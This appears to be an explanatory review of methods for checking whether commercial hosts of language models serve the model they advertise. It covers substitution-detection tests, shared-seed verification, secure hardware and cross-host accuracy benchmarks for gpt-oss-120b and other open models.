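| Share of the cheaper model's answers scoring above 3 | Expected count in the batch | Chance of a flag at two or more | Chance of a flag at eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.2 | Almost 100% | 98% |
| 40% | 8.2 | Almost 100% | 62% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 94% | 5% |

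If every host published its settings, the auditor could calibrate the test to each host and use a lower threshold. Honest hosts that don't document their settings therefore make dishonest hosts harder to catch. In the last row of the table, allowing for undocumented settings removes nearly all of the test's power.

### What the test caught and what it missed

Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, 17 for Qwen and nine for Gemma. They tested short answers of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and long answers of up to 400 tokens at each host's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, for a Gemma endpoint with long answers, and most endpoints stayed below 0.5%. They fixed the list of endpoints and the thresholds before scoring any of the hosts' answers.

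They classed an endpoint as honest based on what its host advertised and documented, plus a short check that it obeyed the temperature setting, because they could not see which model it was running. If one of the 26 endpoints was secretly using a different model for a few requests and the test missed it, they would have counted the miss as a correct result.

To measure power, they built dishonest batches by mixing real answers from six cheaper or older models with answers that they had generated from the claimed model. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that flagged the batch, with the share for 400 requests in the last column:

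| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped | 10% swapped, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, independent host | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, independent host | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
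| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers tested 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. In 13, the test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. It worked best on substitutes from another model family and worst on Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. The 33% result for short answers fits the worked example if roughly a third of the older model's answers score above 3.

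In the most worrying result, shown in the fourth row of the table, the test almost never detected long answers from Qwen3.6-27B when they came from its developer's own platform, even when they made up a quarter of the batch. Doubling the number of requests did not help. The same model was fairly easy to detect on an independent host, so the difference must come from how the developer serves it. One likely explanation is that the developer's default settings make the model choose more predictable tokens. The test counts only answers that are too surprising, so an older model that chooses predictable tokens would pass. A dishonest host could presumably get the same effect by lowering the substitute's temperature.

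The test also cannot distinguish a different model from the named model run with heavily modified settings. One Qwen host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. If the host also published that prompt, an auditor could add it to the list. Endpoints with four-bit weights nearly always passed on short answers. On long answers, the share of audits flagged ranged from zero for the Qwen endpoints to 53% for a Gemma endpoint that also added a system prompt and ignored the temperature setting.

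How likely an accusation is to be correct depends on how common cheating is and how often the test flags honest hosts. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 endpoints swap 10% of requests for the older Qwen model, and an auditor tests each endpoint once with short answers. At a power of 33%, the test would flag about 17 of the 50. Its false-alarm rate averaged about 0.4% across the 17 honest Qwen endpoints. At that rate, it would also flag about four of the 950 honest hosts, and most accusations would be correct. But if every honest host had the 3.5% rate of the worst Qwen endpoint, the test would flag about 33 of them, and two in three accusations would be false.

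An audit costs less than 16 cents in charges from the host, plus two to eight minutes on a GPU, so an auditor can afford to follow up. A second batch of 200 requests would raise the chance of catching the older Qwen model at least once from 33% to 55%, but it would also give an honest host a second chance of being flagged. A single audit of 400 requests would catch the older model 62% of the time, so planning one large test is better than repeating a small one until it flags the host.

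### Why the earlier tests lost their power

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had turned the question into a standard statistical problem, whether two samples come from the same distribution. They collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the endpoint and from a reference deployment. They then counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same character in the same position, and calculated

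distance = average matches within the reference + average matches within the endpoint − 2 × average matches between them

If both samples come from the same model, answers match across the samples as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. The auditor compares this distance with those that arise by chance between two samples from the reference.

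In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test compared tokens instead of characters and had a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Only two of the nine hosts disclosed any change that would affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test, and the paper states that Liang co-founded the company.

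The researchers accepted only two configurations as honest, 32-bit and 16-bit precision. A flag could therefore mean that the host had used a different model, quantized the model more coarsely, added a system prompt or ignored a sampling setting. The same method can detect changes over time by comparing an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the endpoint each question only once. For each question, the researchers also generated 100 answers from a reference deployment. They scored all 101 answers by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens each answer's tokens were, then ranked the endpoint's answer by its score. If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. Over 100 questions, too many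 high or too many low ranks suggest a different model.

The rank-based test usually had more power than Gao and colleagues' character-matching test to detect four-bit quantization, but neither could reliably detect eight-bit copies. The rank-based test was also less sensitive to formatting. Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. The character-matching test flagged the endpoint in every trial, although the ranks gave no reason to suspect it. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the character-matching test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

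Mei and colleagues calibrated versions of both tests on their own list of configurations and allowed each test 200 requests to the endpoint. On short answers with 10% of requests swapped, both tests had zero power. Gao and colleagues' test was somewhat disadvantaged because it had only two answers per prompt instead of ten. But in a separate check with ten answers per prompt, it still failed to detect either of two substitutes in the Qwen setting, even with a quarter of requests swapped.

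Much of the loss of power comes from the long list of honest configurations. When Mei and colleagues kept their own scoring method but fixed the temperature at 1 instead of fitting it, the method's power also fell to zero in three of the four settings.

Partial substitution is also harder for the character-matching test to detect, because the test uses a squared distance. If a host sends one request in ten to a substitute model, its average answer moves only a tenth of the way towards the substitute's, so the squared distance is a hundredth of what full substitution would produce. In the example above, it would be 0.06 instead of 6, and an auditor would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to distinguish it from chance. API-TAIL avoids this problem by counting individual odd answers, because the number contributed by substitution grows in proportion to the number of substituted answers.

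### Hosts that try to avoid detection

A host that expects an audit has other ways to avoid detection besides keeping its substitution rate low. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods against dishonest providers. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary, a provider could escape detection by quantizing the model, by substituting at random, or by recognising benchmark questions and sending those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded that methods relying on software alone are "fundamentally unreliable". They found that tests on text need many requests and miss subtle substitutions, and that numerical noise on real servers defeats checks on token probabilities.

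API-TAIL's results make part of this verdict out of date. Using 200 requests, it detected substitution at least 99% of the time when a model from another family answered a random 10% of them. The verdict still holds when the substitute is a close relative or a quantized copy of the claimed model.

Auditors can also make their requests harder to recognise. Sending one prompt ten times, as Gao et al. did, creates a pattern a host could look for. Zhu et al. and Mei et al. sent each prompt once and took many of their prompts from real chatbot conversations. This removes the most obvious clue, but the host may still notice a new account that sends 200 unrelated questions in an hour and never returns.

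*AgentProv* (2026) gives a model a task and a set of software tools and records which tool it picks, on the grounds that text is becoming a less reliable fingerprint for models that work as agents. The test told apart all 630 pairs of model versions in the evaluation. But it compares the two sets of choices with the same kind of squared distance as Gao and colleagues' test, so a host that swapped the model on only one request in ten would again shrink the difference to a hundredth of what a full swap would produce.

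### What a shared seed adds

All these tests have to work with distributions because the auditor doesn't know which random draws the host made. If the host lets the customer choose the seed, the auditor can repeat the draws and check the answer token by token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, call this method Token-DiFR.

It relies on a way of sampling that most modern serving software uses. Instead of drawing one number between 0 and 1, the software generates a random number for every token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With suitably distributed random numbers, each token has the same chance as before, and the seed fixes all the numbers. For the refund assistant at temperature 1, one seed might give:

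| | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the claimed model | 2.50 | 1.35 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Random number from the seed | 0.20 | 1.90 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Total | 2.70 | 3.25 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

An honest host escalates the case. Rounding might change a total by a hundredth, far too little to close the gap of 0.55 between escalating and looking up. Suppose the host instead runs a four-bit copy that scores looking up at 2.85 and escalating at 1.10. The totals become 3.05 and 3.00, so the host looks up the order. The auditor, who knows the seed and has the original weights, expected an escalation and records a gap of 0.55. When host and auditor choose the same token, the auditor records a gap of zero.

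The auditor runs the host's whole answer through the local model in one pass and computes the gap at every position, given the host's own text up to that point. This is three to five times faster than generating the answer again. It also keeps one token changed by rounding from spoiling the comparison of the tokens after it, which would happen if the auditor generated a second answer and compared the two.

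More than 98% of tokens from honest servers exactly matched the reference. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 100 tokens from an honest server showed a noticeable gap, while one in 100 from a server using four-bit weights had a gap above 1.04. Karvonen and colleagues average the gaps over many tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, a four-bit server's average over 300 tokens (about 225 words) exceeded an honest server's in more than 999 of 1,000 random comparisons. An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate below 1% needs somewhat more than 300 tokens, but at 1,000 tokens the separation was practically complete.

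An auditor who can judge answers one at a time can also catch partial substitution easily. If a host sends 10% of its requests to a four-bit copy, an auditor who checks 30 long answers at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one substituted answer. API-TAIL is designed to ignore four-bit copies, and against the older Qwen model it needed 400 longer answers to reach similar power.

A dishonest host can adjust the temperature of a quantized model until its answers are, on average, as surprising as the original model's. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, this made a test based on average surprisal little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still worked because changing the temperature changes which tokens the model picks, and the auditor can check each one against the shared seed.

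But even this method depends on which set-ups count as honest. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the serving program they used as the reference, the average gap was 0.06, larger than the 0.05 they measured for the four-bit copy. They left those runs out of the honest baseline in their main results and wrote that users must decide whether to accept such differences. When they pooled the remaining honest set-ups, the standard version of the test also could not tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for this model.

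The host has to cooperate a little, by accepting a seed with each request and saying how its software turns the seed into random numbers. vLLM already provides both, so a host that uses it has nothing to build. A host that refuses saves no computation and gives up an easy way to prove that it is honest. The method would need changes for hosts that use a small model to draft tokens for the large one. This is a common way to speed up answers, but the researchers did not test it.

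### Spot checks at temperature zero

Without a shared seed, an auditor can request answers at temperature zero, where there are no random draws to reproduce. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per host. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the eight-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further. The researchers found from the answers that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

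Such spot checks are good at finding mistakes but easy to cheat. A dishonest host could run the full model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else, and most customers don't use temperature zero. Auditors also can't make these checks on the leading closed models that no longer accept a temperature setting.

A host can also cooperate by sending a short fingerprint of the model's internal computation with its answer. In Activation-DiFR, the host makes this fingerprint by compressing the internal numbers that the model computes at a token. The auditor computes a fingerprint from the reference weights and compares it with the host's. Karvonen and colleagues detected four-bit quantization this way from only two tokens, without a shared seed.

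The fingerprint shows that somebody ran the right model over the text, but not that this model wrote it. A dishonest provider could generate the answer with a small model, then run the large model over it to produce the fingerprint. The researchers argue that this would take as much computation as the provider was trying to save. But by their own figures, reading text is several times faster than writing it, so the provider might still save some computation.

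### Closed models need somebody who has the weights

An auditor who cannot download the weights cannot use API-TAIL, the rank-based test or either version of DiFR. A buyer who gets a closed model through a reseller can still compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's endpoint. This check is useful because earlier studies, cited by Mei and colleagues, found commercial gateways making false claims about their models. But the comparison relies on the developer's endpoint being genuine, so it cannot show whether the developer itself sends some requests to a smaller model.

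In principle, zero-knowledge proofs could solve this by letting a provider prove that it carried out a certain computation without revealing the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) gives two reasons why current systems do not suit commercial services. The most efficient one takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal server takes to read the prompt. It also proves the result for a simplified copy of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed decimal places, not for the model that answers customers.

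A provider could instead sign a receipt that names the model behind each answer. *FlashProve-Next* dismisses this because the signature comes from the party under suspicion. A receipt alone cannot reveal that the provider used a different model, but if other evidence later does, the provider has signed a false statement about a specific answer.

Cai and colleagues recommend secure hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how it works on current chips. The processor encrypts the memory in which the model runs, so the server's operator cannot read or alter it. When the software starts, the hardware computes a measurement of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer checks the signature and the measurement before sending a request. If the measurement covers the weights and the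 serving software, the operator cannot swap either without changing the measurement.

Encrypting the connection between processor and graphics chip slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). However, as *FlashProve-Next* notes, customers have to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and its defences against attacks. A scheme built on particular graphics chips also does not cover models that run on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

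Secure hardware alone can't show customers that a closed model is the one they are paying for. The measurement is in effect a long number that changes if anything in the loaded files changes. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and work out what the number should be. Customers of a closed model can only check whether the number has changed, so they need somebody they trust to examine the weights, test the model and publish the number. In December 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, who could do this if their contracts gave them access to the weights.

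*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the auditor needs access only once, before the service starts. Many reasoning models show the user a short summary of their reasoning next to the answer. The auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. Later, without access to the provider's servers or logs, the auditor counts the words in a published summary and checks whether the count fits the model the provider named.

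In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues reliably detected a change of model family or size, with few false alarms. They count a quantized copy as the same model. The method works less well if somebody has rewritten the summary. It also checks only which model wrote the summary, so a provider could generate the summary with the named model and the answer separately with a cheaper one.

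## Comparing one open model, gpt-oss-120b, across its hosts

A host can run exactly the weights it advertises and still give worse answers than its competitors. The best-documented case is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. More than a dozen companies serve it, and anyone with enough GPUs can run their own copy for comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested the hosts that August and found large differences between them. A year later it turned the comparison into a regular index.

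### The mathematics test of August 2025

For the first comparison, Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition, 32 times on each host, requesting "high" reasoning effort. Willison (2025) lists the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita and Together AI all scored 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. Parasail scored 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

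Chance can't explain most of the differences between hosts. At an accuracy of about 90%, a single run's score has a standard deviation of at most 5.5 points, and the average of 32 runs has a standard deviation of about one point. Azure was 13 points behind the leaders. Parasail was only one problem behind, which could well be chance.

CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, so its customers knew they were getting something different, although its press release promised that the models "retain original accuracy". Azure's customers had no warning that they were getting medium reasoning effort when they asked for high. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of the serving program vLLM, which ignored the reasoning setting. Customers could hardly have noticed, since their requests still succeeded and the model at medium effort solved 24 of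 30 competition problems.

Microsoft repaired the fault within days. By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both risen to 93.3%, while Amazon scored 80.0% and Google Vertex, new to the comparison, scored 83.3%. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's score, but the research group Epoch AI later found a possible cause. When Epoch AI used Amazon's endpoint through the gateway OpenRouter, the reasoning setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

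### Why gpt-oss-120b is easy to serve badly

On 11 August 2025, OpenAI published a guide for hosts, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025). According to the guide, the model is unusual because OpenAI trained it on conversations in the company's own format, called harmony. Every host has to convert its customers' requests into that format. A faulty conversion makes the answers worse and affects tool calls most.

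A tool call is a model's request for a program to do something, such as look up an order. The model writes the call as text, which the host's software must recognise and pass on in a standard form. If the software misreads the text, the customer's program won't run the tool, even though the model requested the right one. The model can also call tools partway through its reasoning. The host must then return the reasoning with the call and accept that reasoning back with the next request, because otherwise the model has to continue without its earlier plan.

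The number format also caused trouble, because OpenAI released most of the weights only in MXFP4, a four-bit format so new that hosts had to adapt their software to it. Four-bit weights usually suggest that a host has reduced a model's precision to cut costs, but here four bits is the original precision.

OpenAI also supplied a compatibility test, which sends a host a series of tool-calling tasks several times each. A sound host should produce no invalid requests, get more than 90% of tasks right at least once, and get more than 90% right every time. The last requirement is much stricter than the second, because an endpoint that handles each task correctly nine times in ten will get it right five times in a row only 59% of the time. Even so, Kundel describes it as a smoke test, which catches major faults but does not establish that a host's answers are as accurate as they should be.

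Willison points out that checking a host would be easy if models were reliably deterministic. A developer could publish requests with their correct outputs, and any mismatch would reveal a fault. Because answers vary even at temperature zero, testers have to compare scores over many questions and runs, which costs far more.

### How the Endpoint Accuracy Index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August 2026. The company first builds a reference deployment from the developer's official weights, at the precision the developer recommends. The reference for gpt-oss-120b runs on eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with SGLang, another widely used serving program (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*). The company publishes the software version and settings, so a host that disputes its score can check it by rebuilding the reference.

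Artificial Analysis then puts the same three tests to the reference and to every endpoint:

| Test | Questions | Repeats | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, on calling tools | 500 | 3 | Misread tool calls, limits on tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert-level knowledge and reasoning | 250 | 10 | Short output limits, reduced reasoning, low precision |
| AA-LCR, on finding and combining facts in about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 25 | Short context windows, truncated input, empty answers |

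It runs every endpoint at the same temperature, with the highest reasoning mode and the longest output that the endpoint supports. It divides the endpoint's score on each of three tests by the reference's score and averages the results with equal weight, so an endpoint that matches the reference gets 100%.

Averaging can make a serious fault look mild. Some endpoints scored 22% on the tool-calling test, which is only 59% of the reference's score of 37%. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index score would be (59 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3, or about 86%. But a customer who uses the model mainly to call tools would get about 40% fewer correct calls than from the reference.

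Artificial Analysis uses the repeated runs to estimate how much each endpoint's score varies by chance. Suppose an endpoint scores 21%, 22% and 23% on the tool-calling test. The average is 22% and the standard deviation is 1 point, so the standard error is 1 ÷ √3, or 0.58 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the true variation, so the company multiplies the standard error by 4.30, from Student's t-distribution, instead of the usual 1.96. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 22% plus or minus 2.5 points. The company then combines the intervals from the three tests and adds the uncertainty in the reference's own runs. An endpoint is at parity if the resulting interval around its index score includes 100%, meaning its result is within the range expected of the reference.

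Parity means only that the test found no difference, and an endpoint whose runs vary a lot can pass more easily because its interval is wider. The rule also produces false alarms: if 15 endpoints all matched the reference, about one comparison in 20 would still fall outside the interval. If the comparisons were independent, at least one endpoint would more likely than not be wrongly flagged.

The interval also doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. AA-LCR produces 625 answers per endpoint, all to the same 25 questions. Repeating these questions is a sound way to test whether an endpoint reproduces the reference on them, but it gives much less information about how large the loss would be on a customer's own documents.

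### What the index found for gpt-oss-120b

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts, with scores from 78% to 104% of the reference. Ten of them had also taken the mathematics test in August 2025:

| Host | AIME 2025 median, 20 August 2025 | Endpoint Accuracy Index, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 80.0% | 104% |
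| Nebius | 93.3% | 102% |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 98% |
| Microsoft Azure | 93.3% | 97% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 97% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | 83.3% | 78% |

The other five (Baseten, CoreWeave, Crusoe, SambaNova and Scaleway) scored between 98% and 100%.

Amazon rose from last place in 2025 to first, while Together AI fell from joint first to ninth out of ten. The hosts have had more than a year to change their set-ups, but the tests also differ. A host can solve nearly all the competition problems and still mishandle tool calls and long documents, because the problems require neither. Even in 2025 the order depended on the test. The blogger Nils Durner noted that a different host led on each of three benchmarks that Artificial Analysis was then running.

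Price was a poor guide to accuracy. CoreWeave was the cheapest host, at about 7 cents per task, and matched the reference. Together AI charged 35 cents and scored 81%. Cerebras, the most expensive, charged 76 cents and scored 92%, but its customers were paying for speed, and it finished a task in under a minute.

Artificial Analysis also found that some endpoints wrote far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested level of effort. This happened at Azure in 2025, and the effect is the same whether or not the host intended it. At some endpoints, short context windows cut off long documents. On GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the main cause of lower scores was a limit on output length. A reasoning model that reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning never gives an answer, and the most restrictive endpoints scored at most half as high as the reference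 on Humanity's Last Exam.

For both models, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. Customers can easily check for this warning sign by counting the tokens they receive, but somebody has to run a reference to establish how many the model would normally write.

Customers can take a limit into account before they buy if the host publishes it. When Epoch AI compared hosts of several open models, it found less excusable problems that customers could not have learned about from the documentation. SiliconFlow, Cerebras and another host cut answers off below their advertised maximum, even when the request set a higher limit. Other hosts returned empty or truncated answers without having reached any limit.

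The index scores depend on choices that Artificial Analysis makes. In October, under version 1.0 of its method, it gave Google Vertex 72%, Together AI 77% and Cerebras 87%. Of the 13 endpoints with scores under both versions, 12 scored between one and six points higher under version 1.1. Twelve competitors are unlikely to have improved at the same time, so changes to the test probably account for much of the rise. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two of the 25 long-document questions, introduced a new AI judge and increased the number of repeats. Because every score is a ratio to the same reference, a slightly lower result for the reference would also raise all the hosts' scores. The order of the hosts hardly changed, but a rise from 93% to 97% does not necessarily mean that a host improved its service.

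### Telling a real gap from chance

Epoch AI also tested how much a tester's own choices affect scores. It ran gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and varied the prompt wording and the temperature. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Four popular benchmarking programs differ in these settings, with four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

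A buyer might conclude that one prompt is six points better than another. But for a score of 77% on 198 questions, the 95% confidence interval is

0.77 ± 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198)

which is 77% plus or minus 5.9 points, or from about 71% to 83%. Both ends of Epoch AI's range lie well inside it. For the difference between two such scores the margin is wider still, at about eight points, because both are uncertain. Someone who picks out the highest and lowest of several scores will also find a larger gap than between two chosen in advance.

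Every setting faced the same 198 questions, so a lucky or unlucky choice of questions would have affected all of them alike, and the true margin for a difference should be narrower than the one calculated here. But Epoch AI also found that scores varied over a similar range when it reran the same implementation, so the spread is no evidence that the prompt or the temperature made any difference.

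The gap in tool calling is a different matter. The reference scored 37% and the weakest endpoints 22% on 500 questions. The margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 500 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 500)

or about 5.6 points. The observed gap of 15 points is more than five standard errors, and two endpoints of equal accuracy would produce one that large less than once in a million comparisons. This treats each score as if it came from a single run. The three repeats make it more certain still.

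Agent tests are even harder to compare, because the tester has to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes the results back. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved OpenAI's GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service test through its own interface than through the standard one that most hosts copy from OpenAI. A tester who used the standard interface for every model, for fairness, would have seriously underrated MiniMax's.

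### Models on which hosts mostly agree

Hosts can differ less than they do for gpt-oss-120b. When Artificial Analysis launched the index, most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro scored on par with the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it. That result is now out of date because DeepSeek replaced the model with a new version on 13 August 2026. Artificial Analysis lists eight hosts for the new version but gives no accuracy scores for them.

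Kimi K3 is a more recent large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. All 11 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scored between 95% and 101% in November 2026. Amazon, Together AI, Nebius and Parasail serve both Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b. Together AI scored 101% on Kimi K3 and 81% on gpt-oss-120b, so a general weakness in its service can't explain the lower score.

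Epoch AI found that hosts serve new models noticeably worse than established ones and that the faults disappear over time. The repairs of August 2025 fit this pattern. But it cannot explain why two hosts of gpt-oss-120b were still around 20% below the reference 15 months after the release, while nearly all hosts of the much newer Kimi K3 matched theirs. One possible reason is gpt-oss-120b's unusual conversation format. Hosts may also see little point in repairing their set-up for an older model. In addition, Moonshot had given hosts of Kimi K3 a way to check their work.

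### A developer that tests its competitors

Moonshot released its Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests for hosts, with an earlier model, Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking on other companies' endpoints. Many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot locked the temperature and the cut-off for unlikely tokens on its own interface. Moonshot still found other differences at many hosts.

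The verifier has six parts:

| Test | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Preliminary check | Hosts that do not enforce the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Basic faults in handling images, within five minutes |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025, with long answers | Damage from quantization and faults in the memory that stores earlier tokens |
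| Tool-calling test | Calls made at the wrong time or in the wrong form |
| SWE-Bench, programming tasks | Faults that appear only over a long series of steps |

A host has to pass the preliminary check before the others begin. The tool-calling test compares a host's decisions with those of Moonshot's own endpoint, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × calls made by both ÷ (calls made by the host + calls made by Moonshot)

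Suppose Moonshot's endpoint calls a tool on 400 requests and the host calls one on 380, with 340 requests in common. F1 is then (2 × 340) ÷ (400 + 380), or 0.87. A host that made the right number of calls but on the wrong requests would score much lower. Even an honest host won't reach exactly 1, because the model's output varies from run to run.

Moonshot ran the full set of tests one after another on two servers with eight GPUs each. This took about 15 hours, or about 240 GPU-hours. A host can easily spare that much GPU time before it launches a model, but few customers would use it to check a supplier. Moonshot has also offered hosts early access to new models for testing and has worked with the makers of vLLM and SGLang to fix problems in their software. Those fixes reach every host that installs the update.

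Moonshot has good reason to want accurate hosts, because users who get bad answers may blame the model. But it also sells access to Kimi models, so it competes with the companies it tests. It chooses the tests, takes the official scores from its own endpoint, and plans to publish a leaderboard. A host that differs from Moonshot's endpoint will look worse even if its answers are equally good, and Moonshot has little to gain from publicising its own faults. Other companies can rerun most of the tests because the code is public, but Moonshot has not released the SWE-Bench test. Artificial Analysis' results offer an independent check because they use a reference that Moonshot does not run. They put Moonshot's endpoint at 100%, level with Modal and Nebius and one point behind Parasail and Together AI.

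Because a dishonest host can recognise public test questions, both Moonshot's verifier and Artificial Analysis' index work best against mistakes.

### Failed requests and borrowed references

Accuracy is only part of what a buyer needs to know. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosts of open models in the last quarter of 2025. Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models, but they differed widely in speed, context length and error reporting. The researchers did not test accuracy. Several of them work for AI Ping, which routes requests between hosts and so benefits if buyers believe that hosts differ.

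Some hosts answered a failed request with a success code and an empty reply, so a tester could not tell whether the host had failed or the model had written nothing. Testers also count failures differently. Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. Where Artificial Analysis has several runs from the same date, it uses the one with the fewest errors, and it reports reliability separately. DeepInfra's endpoint for gpt-oss-120b scored 98% on accuracy in November but failed 31.6% of requests in Artificial Analysis' monitoring. If failures were independent, Epoch AI's retries would recover nearly all of these requests, since four attempts in a row would fail only about 1% of the time. But rate limits can block the retries too, and Epoch AI found that these limits substantially lowered some hosts' scores.

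The choice of reference can also distort a comparison. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b and found AIME 2025 scores from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. The paper's abstract gives the gap as 12.5 points, which its own results do not support. These scores are all far below the 80% or more that Artificial Analysis measured at most hosts, so the two studies must have run the model very differently.

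*Token Arena* also measured how closely each endpoint's choice of words matched a reference. For gpt-oss-120b, the reference was the Cerebras endpoint, which Artificial Analysis puts at 92% of its self-hosted copy. A host that served the model exactly as OpenAI released it could therefore differ from the reference and seem to have altered the model.

### Closed models and league tables

As with tests for substitution, outsiders who lack a closed model's weights have no reference deployment to compare its endpoint with. *Token Arena* describes its similarity measure as "undefined by construction" for models that only their owner serves.

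Outsiders can still check a developer's published scores, as Epoch AI does by comparing reported GPQA-Diamond results with those from its own runs. This can expose an exaggerated score or an unusual test set-up. For a closed model, though, Epoch AI's requests go to an endpoint that the developer controls, so a match shows that the service performs as reported, but not that it runs the model as well as possible.

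League tables rank companies' models by scores obtained in this way, and the better tables print error bars. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives a margin beside each score, from less than one point to 5.5 points. Readers who ignore these margins can easily mistake chance differences for a real ranking. In a table by the US standards institute NIST, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. That one-point gap amounts to two questions and is well within the margin of nearly six points for the difference. When NIST combined all its tests into a single rating, the two models were clearly different, with Opus at 999 ± 27 and DeepSeek at 800 ± 28.

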